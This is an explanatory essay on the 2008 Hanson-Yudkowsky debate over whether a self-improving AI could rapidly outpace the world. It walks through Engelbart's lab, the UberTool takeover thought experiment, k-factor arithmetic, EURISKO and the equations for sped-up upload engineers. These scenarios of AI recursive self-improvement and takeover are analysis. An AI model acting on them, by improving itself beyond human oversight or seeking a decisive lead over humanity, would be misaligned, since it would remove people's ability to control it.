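# Yudkowsky's "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" (2008): why tools that improve tools did not explode

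## Engelbart's plan and Hanson's challenge

"Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 26 November 2008. It was part of his debate there with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about whether a self-improving AI could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson pointed to an apparent precedent in the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools and then used them to build better ones. The team was skilled, early, and largely right about where computers were going, yet it never came close to outpacing the rest of the world. Hanson asked why anyone should expect more of a self-improving AI.

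Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the mental work that goes into making better tools, and that most of the progress Engelbart's team relied on came from outside the team. He thought an AI that could do that mental work itself would be in a very different position.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts from both sides. *Foom* is the debate's name for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. *Takeoff* is a broader term for the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, whether fast or slow, and whether inside one project or across a whole economy. Hanson accepted that the world's growth rate had jumped before and might jump again, but he doubted that such a jump could stay confined to a small team or a single machine.

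### A team that makes its own tools

Engelbart (1962) set out his plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report written at the Stanford Research Institute for the United States Air Force. He started from the observation that everyone thinks with the help of physical objects, language, methods of work, and training in the use of all these. Because these parts form a system, he expected an improvement in any one of them to set off a chain of improvements in the others. He saw no reason why a person's intellectual effectiveness could not improve as much as travel had since the days of the horse and the sailboat.

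Engelbart wanted to add the computer to the system as a new object. He described an architect working at a screen about three feet on a side. The architect enters a floor slab and concrete walls, and the building takes shape on a picture of the hillside. He asks the computer, which he calls his "clerk", about glare, and learns that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. No such computer system existed in 1962, and the research programme was meant to produce one.

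Engelbart wanted to begin with computer programmers rather than architects, and he gave nine reasons. Several were practical. For example, a program has an unambiguous form that a computer can process, and it is easy to check whether it works. The last reason, which caught Hanson's interest forty-six years later, was that research on computer aids consists largely of programming, so anything that made programmers more effective would also make the researchers more effective. Engelbart called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan, by which he meant positive feedback in the engineering sense.

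Engelbart proposed having four to six energetic people develop tools for their own programming, focusing on whatever kind of programming their research turned out to require. They should first build quick, rough tools and use them to reach the harder improvements. They could put off elaborate measurement because a real gain would be obvious to everyone. Only if no gain had appeared after a year or so would they need to be more scientific.

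Engelbart proposed dividing the work between two groups once the idea had proved successful. One would keep improving the tools that all the researchers used, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while the other turned the results into systems for people in other occupations. Those people would receive a basic problem-solving kit and a toolmaker's kit for extending it. He thought the first stage of research "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely."

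Engelbart's plan was a deliberate self-improvement loop, but never a closed one. The programme would begin by borrowing from psychology, display technology, management science and half a dozen other fields. Engelbart assumed that the first stage would change the researchers' language and methods but leave their equipment much as it was. He also wanted to share the programme's products with the world.

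### The laboratory, 1963 to 1977

Funding came slowly, and in the memoir that accompanies *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Engelbart recalled a series of polite refusals, including one from an agency that thought Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise for him to find staff. In early 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded a project of his, and NASA and the Air Force later added support.

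Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, describe how the team built each tool, tested it while still inventing it, and then refined it. The staff were the first users of the tools they built. This process produced the On-Line System (NLS), which let a person write, edit, run programs and keep a schedule through one machine, with a mouse in one hand and a five-key keyset under the other.

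On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about a thousand computer professionals at a conference in San Francisco. The 90-minute session was later called "the Mother of All Demos". The audience saw a mouse, linked text and video conferencing, most of them for the first time. Irby, who had not known what to expect, was "completely blown away". He went to the laboratory the following week, and the personnel department told him it had no openings. He sat there until the man in charge of engineering came out to see him, and ended up working at the laboratory for seven years.

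Hanson writes that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, but the laboratory declined more slowly than that. Engelbart estimated that he had about 18 people in 1969 and about 45 in 1976, with a peak around 1974. (Bardini and Friedewald put the team at some 30 by 1969.) ARPA and the Air Force funded the laboratory until 1977, but from 1974 the money went increasingly to applications and to goals that other organisations had set, and Engelbart's own line of research "virtually stopped". In 1977 the institute transferred the system to a company called Tymshare.

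The later date makes the example a little stronger than Hanson made it, because a team with fourteen years of funding, at least ten of them on its own programme, had a fair amount of time to show compounding gains. But the laboratory also had problems in those years that had little to do with whether tools can improve tools. Bardini and Friedewald report that several veterans central to building NLS left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. In 1972 Engelbart divided the staff into groups for compulsory weekly meetings on personal and organisational development, which caused a crisis in the laboratory. The history of a single laboratory cannot show how far it would have got with a settled staff and a patient sponsor.

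### UberTool

Hanson discussed an imaginary company before turning to Engelbart. In "Fund UberTool?", posted on 12 November 2008, he said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Some of these relations form circles, so that A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. Where the circles are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools may improve together very quickly. Hanson called these episodes storms of mutual improvement. He wrote that they usually die out, and that only three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

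Hanson then imagined a venture capitalist who receives a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm has chosen a set of tools that aid one another and will spend millions pushing them through such a storm. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries, which is what Hanson meant by "take over the world". The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify an investment. Hanson asked what would convince you that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

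Yudkowsky did not reject the scenario outright, but he replied in the comments that the firm would need an innovation on the scale of human brains or industry. He added that a founder who talked about discounted cash flows probably did not believe in the plan.

The next day, in "Engelbart as UberTool?", Hanson named the person he thought had come closest to carrying out such a plan. Soon after computers, the most powerful invention of his century, arrived, Engelbart understood that they were unusually well suited to mutual improvement. He foresaw in detail what the tools would look like and led a capable team for years in pursuing the idea. Hanson asked what would be a perfect storm for a takeover by tools if this was not. He conceded that Engelbart never suggested his team could advance far and fast enough to take over the world, even with better funding. The concession matters because Engelbart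 meant to give his improvements away, while UberTool hoards its own. Hanson still asked what odds an informed observer in the 1960s should have given the team, whatever its intentions.

In "Friendly Teams", on 15 November, Hanson wrote that Engelbart's team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything." Its tools did not seem to have made its members radically productive, even at improving their tools. Hanson doubted it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and watched a demonstration of modern software. He argued that, besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights" before they work well, and that these usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. A small team working in private cannot supply them, however good its vision.

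The fate of the laboratory's own software fits this explanation well. Engelbart's staff had electronic mail and a shared, searchable archive of documents in regular use by 1970 and 1971. According to Bardini and Friedewald, nobody outside the laboratory adopted these features, because simpler and weaker mail programs had already spread over the ARPA network. This is evidence against a small team being able to set the pace for everyone else, but weaker evidence on whether such a team could get far ahead in private, which Engelbart never tried.

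Hanson added that he could not recall any small team gaining sudden power through rapidly improving tools. He noted that some people worry that a small group of AI minds, or even one, will find a way to improve itself rapidly and take over the world, and he asked, "But what makes that scenario reasonable if the UberTool scenario is not?"

Hanson was asking for a relevant difference, not proving that none exists. The historical evidence behind his challenge is also thin, since hardly anyone has attempted an UberTool. Still, it is reasonable to expect anyone who predicts foom to name something that a self-improving AI would have and Engelbart's team lacked. A day later, in comments on another of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky offered his first candidate, "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought it helped to explain why human brains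 had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and that he did not see why AIs should enjoy more cumulative advantage than human tool teams. They disagreed about this for the rest of the debate.

### The number k

Yudkowsky used a quantity from nuclear physics to explain when self-improvement runs away and when it dies out. In a post of 24 November, he described the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the reactor, and others strike more uranium atoms and split them. The quantity *k* is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission.

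Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer fifty-seven in place, his team drew out the control rods a little at a time. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. In mid-afternoon they drew the last rod out another twelve inches, which raised k to 1.0006, and this time the radiation kept climbing. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for twenty-eight minutes, long enough for fourteen doublings, or a factor of about 16,000.

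Yudkowsky's point was that a tiny difference in k separates the two outcomes. If a chain reaction starts with a thousand fissions and k is 0.9994, about 549 fissions occur in the thousandth generation after the first, and two or three in the ten-thousandth. If k is 1.0006, the figures are about 1,822 and 400,000. Someone who watched only the first few generations would hardly notice a difference.

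The same arithmetic applies if k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. At k = 0.9, a hundred improvements lead to 90 more, those lead to 81, and so on until the process dies out at a total of about 1,000. A value below 1 can therefore still produce a great deal of progress, here ten times the original hundred, but the process stops unless people keep adding effort from outside. At k = 1.1, the process continues without outside effort, as the hundred lead to 110, then 121, and the fiftieth round alone adds more than 11,000.

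Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. Neutrons are all alike, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and must find a new one each time. Discoveries also have no common unit of measurement. For a self-improving AI, k could at best be an average over many improvements, and it might not hold steady as the easy ones ran out.

Yudkowsky applied the number to Engelbart on 25 November, in a brief reply a day before the full essay. He suggested that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on some kinds of problem but leave much of the work untouched, and that a mouse could not design its successor without human help. So k was below 1, and computer technology still needed a lot of human labour to advance. He added that things might have gone differently if Engelbart had found that every click of the mouse raised his IQ by a point.

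## Why better tools gave Engelbart's team only a small lead

In his 25 November post *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky had put the advantage from a computer at 10%. Hanson doubted the figure. He asked in the comments whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with 1950s tools, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?"

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant 10% as a generous estimate of how much a computer adds to a person's intelligence. He agreed that computers make people far more productive at some jobs, such as calculating difficult integrals. But for foom he cared only about "reinvestable" improvement, meaning gains that help people build better tools, which they can then use to build still better ones. Gains in office work did not count. Some programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor that needs no mouse, and he doubted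 that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

This answers Hanson's question about office workers better than his question about toolmakers, with whom Engelbart's plan began. Yudkowsky granted that people use programming languages to write better programming languages, but he did not say how much they had gained. In the essay on Engelbart, posted the next day, he argued that the gain was small even for toolmakers.

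### A compiler that improves itself

Yudkowsky had already described a kind of self-improvement that stops. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions for the machine, and an optimizing compiler also makes the translated program run faster. Because a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run it on its own code. The new compiler runs faster but translates programs exactly as the old one did. Running it on itself again takes less time but produces the same compiler, with no further gain in speed.

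Yudkowsky then considered a compiler that always runs out of time before it has searched all the possible optimizations, so a faster version would find more of them. Suppose its first pass on itself makes it 20% faster. The new version can search 1.2 times as much in the same time. If the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, which he called an unrealistic assumption, the new version finds improvements worth 1.2 × 20%, or 24%. The next version finds 1.24 × 20%, or 24.8%, and the one after that 24.96%, all measured against the original compiler.

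Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so k is 0.2. The total gain is 20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 and so on, which approaches 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25, so the compiler never becomes more than 25% faster than it was at the start. Under the same rule, the first pass would have to double the compiler's speed to keep the gains from shrinking. Later versions would then run at three times the original speed, four times, five times, and so on.

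In the Engelbart essay, Yudkowsky used the compiler to answer Hanson. He wrote that even a 50% rise in office productivity should not impress anyone asking about foom unless it leads to tools that raise productivity further.

### Hidden labour

Hidden labour is the mental work that our brains do without our noticing and that a tool does not speed up. Yudkowsky's example was that you can notice whether you say the word "apple", but you cannot watch your visual cortex work out what an apple would look like upside down. He thought early AI researchers had mistaken the words and symbols we notice for most of thinking, and so had badly underestimated how hard it would be to make a computer think. He thought Engelbart made the same mistake about helping people to think.

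Engelbart had praised the ability to move text without retyping it. Yudkowsky asked readers to suppose that Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was due to the typewriter. An expected improvement of 20% would then be only 2%.

A standard formula for speeding up part of a job makes this more exact. If a tool makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

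1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. A perfect tool abolishes its share of the work, so that *f*/*s* drops to zero. Abolishing 20% of the labour makes the whole job 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. Abolishing 2% makes it 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02 times as fast. A tool that only doubled the speed of handling text would give 1.11 and 1.01.

If handling text is 2% of the work of writing, no later version of a word processor can improve the total by more than a factor of 1.02, however much earlier versions helped its makers build it. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on many rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky thought that the hard creative work of inventing new uses for computers happens "in the shower", and that a text editor doesn't help with it.

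Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had imagined how people as clever as himself would use a computer, and most users are not that clever. At Microsoft, 43 people had a say in the shutdown menu of Windows Vista. They debated it for more than a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. Yudkowsky wrote that no existing software could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and that doing so would probably require rewiring the brain.

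The argument is clearly structured, but its numbers are suppositions. Yudkowsky had not measured how much of the work of writing goes into struggling with a typewriter, and Engelbart's team mostly wrote programs, which may differ from prose in this respect.

### What Engelbart actually claimed

Yudkowsky said he had read the first parts of the 1962 report and was "reading heavily between the lines of one single paper". The report supports part of his reading.

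Engelbart (1962) imagined a writing machine that would copy a line of type when the writer swept a stylus across it. The writer could begin by putting down thoughts freely, build new drafts from pieces of old ones, and reorder everything when it became tangled. Engelbart expected that writers could then follow more complicated trails of thought and keep special files that fed into their current work, and that these files would make still more complex procedures practical. He wrote that one such innovation could have "far-reaching effects throughout the rest of your capability hierarchy". "Capability hierarchy" was his term for the whole set of skills that a person builds out of simpler ones.

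Engelbart claimed that easier text handling lets people reorganise how they think, which challenges the formula's assumption that the rest of the job stays fixed. A writer who can rearrange an argument in seconds may try five arrangements where she would once have settled for the first. The benefit could then be larger than the time she used to spend struggling with the typewriter. Yudkowsky's typewriter example does not rule this out, because it does not show that the new habits leave the hard part of the work as hard as before.

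To support his view, Yudkowsky cited a science-fiction author from an older generation, who had told him that he went back to the typewriter because the word processor made it too easy to keep polishing. Yudkowsky conceded that the author's difficulty might only reflect the lack of the careful training and design that Engelbart had planned.

To study how writing tools affect thought, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick, because he found it simpler to make a tool worse than to make one better. He recorded that the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization" took 7 seconds to write on a typewriter, 20 by hand and 65 with the brick, or 42 with the brick in large script. He thought that if every pencil had been that awkward, record-keeping would have taken a different form, and with it commerce and government, and many people would have given up on long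 calculations and careful written arguments.

Roach's *Writing Bricks* (2024) quotes a later talk in which Engelbart explained the point of the exercise. He said it was "only a matter of happenstance" that our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do, and that a person who had to write slowly would soon see how much academic work depends on that speed.

Engelbart's experiment with a pencil attached to a brick fits badly with the idea that writing tools hardly matter. The brick made handwriting take 3.25 times as long. If handwriting is 2% of a scholar's labour and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job would take only 4.5% longer. If it is 20%, the job would take 45% longer. Most scholars would probably expect to lose much more than 4.5%, partly because they would stop attempting some kinds of work. But a better pencil might not help as much as the brick hurts, because a bad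 enough pencil can stop someone from writing at all, while a perfect one saves only the time that writing used to take, plus whatever the writer gains by working differently. Engelbart measured only the writing speed. He conjectured the consequences for civilisation, and said they gave his hypothesis about tools and thought only "a little intuitive substantiation".

Engelbart also took unconscious thought into account. At the start of his conceptual framework, he divided a person's mental processing into conscious and unconscious kinds, and added that the unconscious also guides conscious processing. He said he was not trying to raise "native human intelligence". He did not know how the mind builds its understanding of a problem, and he compared the possibilities to growing a garden, coaching a basketball team and assembling a machine. He hoped to find out by trial which outside aids helped.

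Yudkowsky's criticism fits a later part of the report much better. In an imagined demonstration, a researcher named Joe describes a new idea to the computer. It asks him questions for a little over a minute, then produces two possible names, a memory aid, a list of the closest existing ideas and a definition that Joe says is hard to improve. To do this, a computer would have to work with the meaning of what Joe told it, and nobody in 1962 knew how to build one that could. Engelbart called his general picture of the future fanciful, but also conservative.

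The team's first experience with its own tools was mixed. In a 1965 report, Engelbart described a crude editing system in which the writer typed commands along with the text and a computer carried them out later. He used it to compose much of the report. Some parts took "many extra hours" because the system did not suit the way he thought. But he found that using it made "a surprising difference in the work itself", because it revealed new faults and new possibilities. This was the kind of feedback he had hoped for, since it helped him see what to build next, though this is only his own impression.

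### The in-house share

Yudkowsky's other reason would apply even if Engelbart had been right about thought. A small team produces only a tiny share of the progress it depends on, because many engineers elsewhere are working on the hardware and software it uses. Engelbart's laboratory wrote its own programs and built its own five-key handsets, but in 1965 it connected them to a commercial computer, the CDC 160A.

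Yudkowsky imagined a tool that makes a team 50% more productive. The team uses that gain to find a further 10%, and then 1% more, which multiplies its original productivity by about 1.67 (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01). A team of thirty would then do the work of fifty. If the rest of the world has a thousand times as many people working, or thirty thousand, the team would need about seventeen successive gains of 50% to match them, without the gains shrinking.

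Yudkowsky reasoned that if a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work raises the total by only 0.5%, since 0.99 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 1.005. He compared this to a reactor in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction, which makes k, the neutron multiplication factor, far smaller. If hidden labour then reduced an expected 20% improvement to 2%, the total would rise by just 0.02%.

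A 10% improvement is easily lost. Yudkowsky remarked that companies and universities routinely hinder their scientists enough to waste more than 10% of their potential. He also doubted that investors would rush to fund a team with a real advantage. Warren Buffett had earned higher returns than the economy for decades, yet his company had still grown mostly through compound interest rather than outside investment. A team could keep its 10% improvement secret or sell it to everyone, but either way it would not make more progress internally than the rest of the world did. In Yudkowsky's account, the mouse did spread around the world, but slowly, as part of ordinary economic growth.

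A weakness of the 1% calculation is that it adds the team's progress to everyone else's, and such a sum has no upper limit. If the team became 100 times as productive, the total would nearly double, to 0.99 + 1 = 1.99. A small in-house share therefore only delays a team whose own improvements keep compounding, provided that the team's work can replace what it gets from outside. Engelbart's work could not, because his programs did not make faster chips, however good they became. His position was therefore closer to that of the writer whose tool speeds up only part of the job.

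Yudkowsky made an exception for a tool that can replace the outside work. If UberTool "was itself a mind", he wrote, and could automate more and more of the rest of the world's intellectual labour, "then it would be a different story". Such a tool might escape both of his objections, because it could do the thinking that a text editor leaves to its user and take over work that would otherwise need thousands of engineers. But Yudkowsky did not estimate how much of that labour a mind would have to take over before it could pull ahead of the rest of the world, or how long this would take. An AI project also begins by relying on other people's computers and discoveries, as Engelbart's laboratory did.

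### Making your own chips

On 27 November, in "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a group could supply itself. Engelbart had to buy his hardware and electricity, so he could not use his improvements to make them better or cheaper. A group that makes more of what it uses can apply its improvements to more of its work.

In an aside, Yudkowsky added that Engelbart would not have gone foom even if he had made his own chips and generated his own power. Yudkowsky did not think that using computers to make computers was a strong enough advantage to keep k above 1. If so, how little Engelbart made in-house cannot be the main reason he failed. The argument has to rest on how little his tools improved toolmaking, and Yudkowsky gave his judgement of this but no estimate.

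Most of the post is about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky imagined sending technology back to 1950. A nanofactory that could copy itself and came with a library of designs might let its owner take over the world, but a modern computer would not, because making more computers requires chip factories. He called such systems "self-swallowing" because they contain their own supply chain, and he argued that races between the groups that own them would be less stable.

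Yudkowsky thought that even a nanofactory might not give one group a sudden lead. Factories might make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, while rivals advanced at much the same pace, and people would still have to design and debug everything. He saw more danger if the researchers themselves ran on computers. In his example, teams race to build uploads, which are working copies of human minds on computers, and one team is a day ahead. If its uploads run at ten thousand times human speed, they can do about a year of work in an hour and use that time to make themselves faster. Yudkowsky said he did not believe in this scenario, because he expected someone to build a dangerous AI first. He used it only to show how a small lead could grow.

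The story starts when the uploads can already do research by themselves. Yudkowsky had considered factories that make a quarter or half of their own parts, but not the similar case in research, where machines might do half the work for years while people do the rest.

Hanson posted "Dreams of Autarky", selections from his 1999 essay, on the same day. He argued that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They picture a future of small, independent tribes and forget how much everyone now relies on trade. For example, people imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build them. He granted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but said that small groups that traded were too, and remained far ahead.

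Yudkowsky wrote that for a small group to take over the world through one technology, progress in that technology would have to depend only on advances the group could keep producing by itself, and those advances would have to be enough to win. He thought such independence unlikely, for much the same reason that he expected tools to need thousands of small insights from many people.

In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that automating one step of a process brings little benefit while people still control the others, but that the benefit grows sharply once no step needs people. Hanson agreed that automation would increase gradually, but pointed out that a fully automated factory need not make everything itself, because different groups could each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky answered that computers do most of their own calculations, although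 sending data to a specialised machine elsewhere costs almost nothing. He admitted that this example proved nothing, and it has since become much weaker, because people now send much of their heaviest computing to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which a group does without the rest of the world. But a group may not need that independence to lead. UberTool was free to buy anything, as long as it kept its own improvements private. Hanson also did not say what would follow if one system could do most kinds of skilled mental work, which is much of what a research team gets from outsiders. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for a person in conversation. That forecast has held up poorly, since general-purpose models now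 converse fluently, write programs and prove theorems. But the companies that build them still depend on specialised chipmakers and train their models on text written by people all over the world.

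## What counts as recursive, and the test on Intel

Yudkowsky wrote on 25 November that a computer mouse "isn't recursive enough". Hanson replied in the comments that many important innovations let people deliberately improve something they previously could not, and that each such addition makes it easier to improve everything else. He said these changes could raise the rate of growth, although they had very rarely done so, and asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the design of the mind.

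Yudkowsky answered in "Recursive Self-Improvement", posted on 1 December 2008. A programmer writing a chess program uses her knowledge of chess and programming, and a brain produced by natural selection. However good the program is, it doesn't change how her brain works. Suppose instead that someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The task resembles ordinary programming, but the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memories, so it can install the new one in itself and start its next task with a better memory.

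In Yudkowsky's account, farming and science supported more people, let them specialise and gave them better methods, but the basic design of the brain had stayed roughly constant for ten thousand years. With those brains, people's progress had been roughly exponential or a little faster. He expected an AI that could redesign its own thinking to break with that history, because "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not."

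In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson replied that almost anything can look wholly new or like another case of something familiar, depending on which features one picks out. He added that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up further kinds. Yudkowsky thought it a weak response to extend the old trends using a description too coarse to show the new loop. He was right that rewriting a mind differs from inventing farming, but we can't tell from that difference how fast the rewriting would go.

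### Flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky claimed that a process turned on itself "should either flatline or blow up". Progress at a pace familiar to humans would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared meeting that condition to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole. His examples of flatlining were a compiler that speeds itself up once and a program called EURISKO.

Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO in the 1980s. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which proposed or changed heuristics, including themselves. For instance, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat's hardest problem was writing rules that could alter themselves without usually breaking. The program worked on circuit design and on fleets for a war game called Traveller, in which it became champion without having played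 a human before.

Yudkowsky called EURISKO's loop more closed than any before it, yet the program stalled. Its changes to itself led to too few further changes, even with Lenat pruning the rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of the stall, which Hanson found plausible and which had led Lenat to Cyc, a project to give a computer a large stock of everyday knowledge. Both explanations fit this single case, and both imply that a program's ability to rewrite itself is of little use without something else.

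Yudkowsky drew on evolution for evidence that a better-equipped system would not stall. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Natural selection also did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He concluded that even a blind search for better brains had not met diminishing returns up to the human level.

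The commenter Phil Goetz doubted both the evidence and the conclusion. He suggested that conditions might have favoured intelligence for a while, and that only a species that had developed under such conditions would be around to remark on it. He also argued that knowledge builds on itself only when people keep spreading it to new fields. Those who stay in one field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get logarithmic returns, so they need exponentially more resources to keep progressing at the same rate. As he recalled, Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had required exponentially growing investment. By his argument, an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would also get logarithmic returns, because it would be staying in one field.

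Yudkowsky asked what could plausibly slow an AI down, other than a law of diminishing returns, which he said history had nearly ruled out. He wrote that human economies are slowed by bureaucracies that grow in good times, but that an AI would not have them. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, pointed out that whether chipmaking shows increasing or diminishing returns depends on how output is measured. The number of components on a chip had doubled faster than the money and labour going in, which looks like increasing returns, but the returns diminish if output is measured by how many moves ahead a chess program can look.

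Goetz was not satisfied. He would let Yudkowsky call foom probable, but he said that anyone who called it almost inevitable should produce equations with specific numbers. The next day, in "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky wrote that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the course of events quantitatively, because real life would include too many jumps and bottlenecks.

Invented numbers can illustrate what the two men disagreed about. Suppose each improvement doubles an AI's productivity, and the first takes a month. If each improvement needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, each takes three quarters as long, and the AI completes any number of them in under four months. If each needs ten times as much work, the fifth takes 52 years. These are Yudkowsky's two outcomes. But if each needs three times as much work, the AI makes ten improvements in about nine and a half years, becoming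 roughly a thousand times as productive, and its progress then slows further. Three is not a finely tuned value, so the keyhole may be much wider than he thought. Real research would not keep to a fixed multiplier, and in 2008 nobody had a good estimate of it for AI.

### Bonds and uploads

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, posted on 5 December, Yudkowsky tried again to explain what he meant. He described a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend is persuaded to invest and buys a $10,000 ten-year bond that pays $500 a year, but he spends the $500 too. He has used his earnings to raise his earning power, but only once. His total earnings used to grow by $100,000 a year and now grow by $100,500.

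Buying another $100 bond every year would not help much. If the friend unexpectedly received $10,000, he would still buy only his usual $100 bond, so the windfall would make no lasting difference to his income. It would make a lasting difference if he always invested half of any money he found. Yudkowsky also allowed for a real but very weak loop, such as reinvesting 0.1% of all earnings.

If an investor holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the holding grows by 4% a year. It doubles in about 18 years and reaches about $711,000 after 50. An investor who spent all the interest would still have $100,000.

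Yudkowsky wrote the difference as a step from

y = F(t)

to

dy/dt = F(y)

The friend's steady income gives y = At, a straight line, where the total *y* depends only on how much time has passed. Reinvestment gives dy/dt = Ay, where *y* grows at a rate that depends on how large it already is. Leaving aside the starting amount, the solution is the exponential curve y = e^(At).

Yudkowsky then applied the step to Moore's Law, which he used loosely for any steady exponential improvement in computers. He wrote the speed of computers as s = e^t. If speed doubles every 18 months, one unit of *t* is about 26 months. Then he supposed that the engineers were uploads, running on the chips they designed. Whenever the chips became faster, the engineers would get more thinking done in a calendar month. Let *y* be the total time that the engineers have experienced. It accumulates at the speed of their chips,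 and that speed now depends on *y* instead of on the calendar:

dy/dt = e^y

Dividing by e^y and integrating gives −e^(−y) = t − C, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

where *C* depends on the starting point. If *y* is 0 when *t* is 0, then *C* is 1. The speed of the chips is e^y, which equals 1/(1 − t). It has doubled at t = 0.5, is ten times the original at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99, and has no limit as *t* approaches 1, about 26 months after the start. Yudkowsky also put it in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes 18 months of the engineers' time but only nine on the calendar, the third four and a half, and so on. These add up to 36 months, because here the engineers speed up only when a doubling is complete.

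The infinity comes from assuming that every doubling takes the engineers the same 18 months of their own time. If each doubling took them twice as much of their own time as the one before, the extra difficulty would cancel their extra speed, and chips would go on doubling every 18 calendar months.

Yudkowsky knew that no one can do infinite computation in a finite time. He allowed for chips not improving at all for ten years of the engineers' time, which would last about eight weeks at 64 times human speed. He also assumed that robots and sensors would speed up along with the chips, so no one had to wait for experiments or factories. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and not even very interesting, because it makes minds faster without making them smarter.

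### Not recursive enough

Hanson complained that "recursive" now had two meanings. It could mean that growth accelerates, in which case it was an open question whether sped-up engineers, or any other example, would qualify. It could also mean a loop in which each factor helps the next to grow, but he knew of loops like that in which growth did not accelerate, so whether it would in any given case was still open. He added that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

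When Yudkowsky offered the step from F(t) to F(y) as his definition, Hanson replied that one either makes such a substitution or does not. This made it unclear how Engelbart could be "not recursive enough", since the definition did not allow for degrees.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had lacked a strong, sustained recursion. Like Lenat's program, Engelbart had used his skill to make something that added to that skill. Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's computer technology to bonds that "paid a relatively low coupon on further scientific prowess", and the gains were too small for him to make many more such improvements.

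This is a better answer than the equations because it includes the quantity Hanson asked for. In the bond example, the strength of the loop is the share reinvested times the rate of interest, 0.8 × 0.05. The substitution doesn't measure strength, and Yudkowsky himself misjudged its effect when he told Hanson that the recursive version would be slower than the original where returns are less than proportional. Turning an amount into a speed makes growth faster in the long run even when returns diminish. For example, y = √t reaches 10 when *t* is 100. The recursive version, dy/dt = √y, starting just above zero, gives y = t²/4, which is about 2,500 at the same point.

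Yudkowsky eventually proposed using "recursion" to describe how much a system's progress changes when it has more or less of its own product. The change could be tremendous or only a small fraction. Hanson said he did not know where to draw the line between a tremendous change and a small one, and did not see how to define it outside a very simple model.

### Asking an engineer

Yudkowsky had already applied this test to Intel. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, had argued that computers already helped design the next generation of computers, so the industry was improving itself. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or if someone gave them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they could not learn how the chips worked.

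Yudkowsky guessed that changing the computers Intel's engineers used would affect their rate of progress "not all that much". A doubling that normally took 18 months might take 19 with older machines and 17 with newer ones. Ten years of Moore's Law multiplies computing power by about 100, so he was guessing that a hundredfold change in the engineers' computers would alter the pace of progress by about 6%. He had never worked at Intel, and he invited correction from anyone who had.

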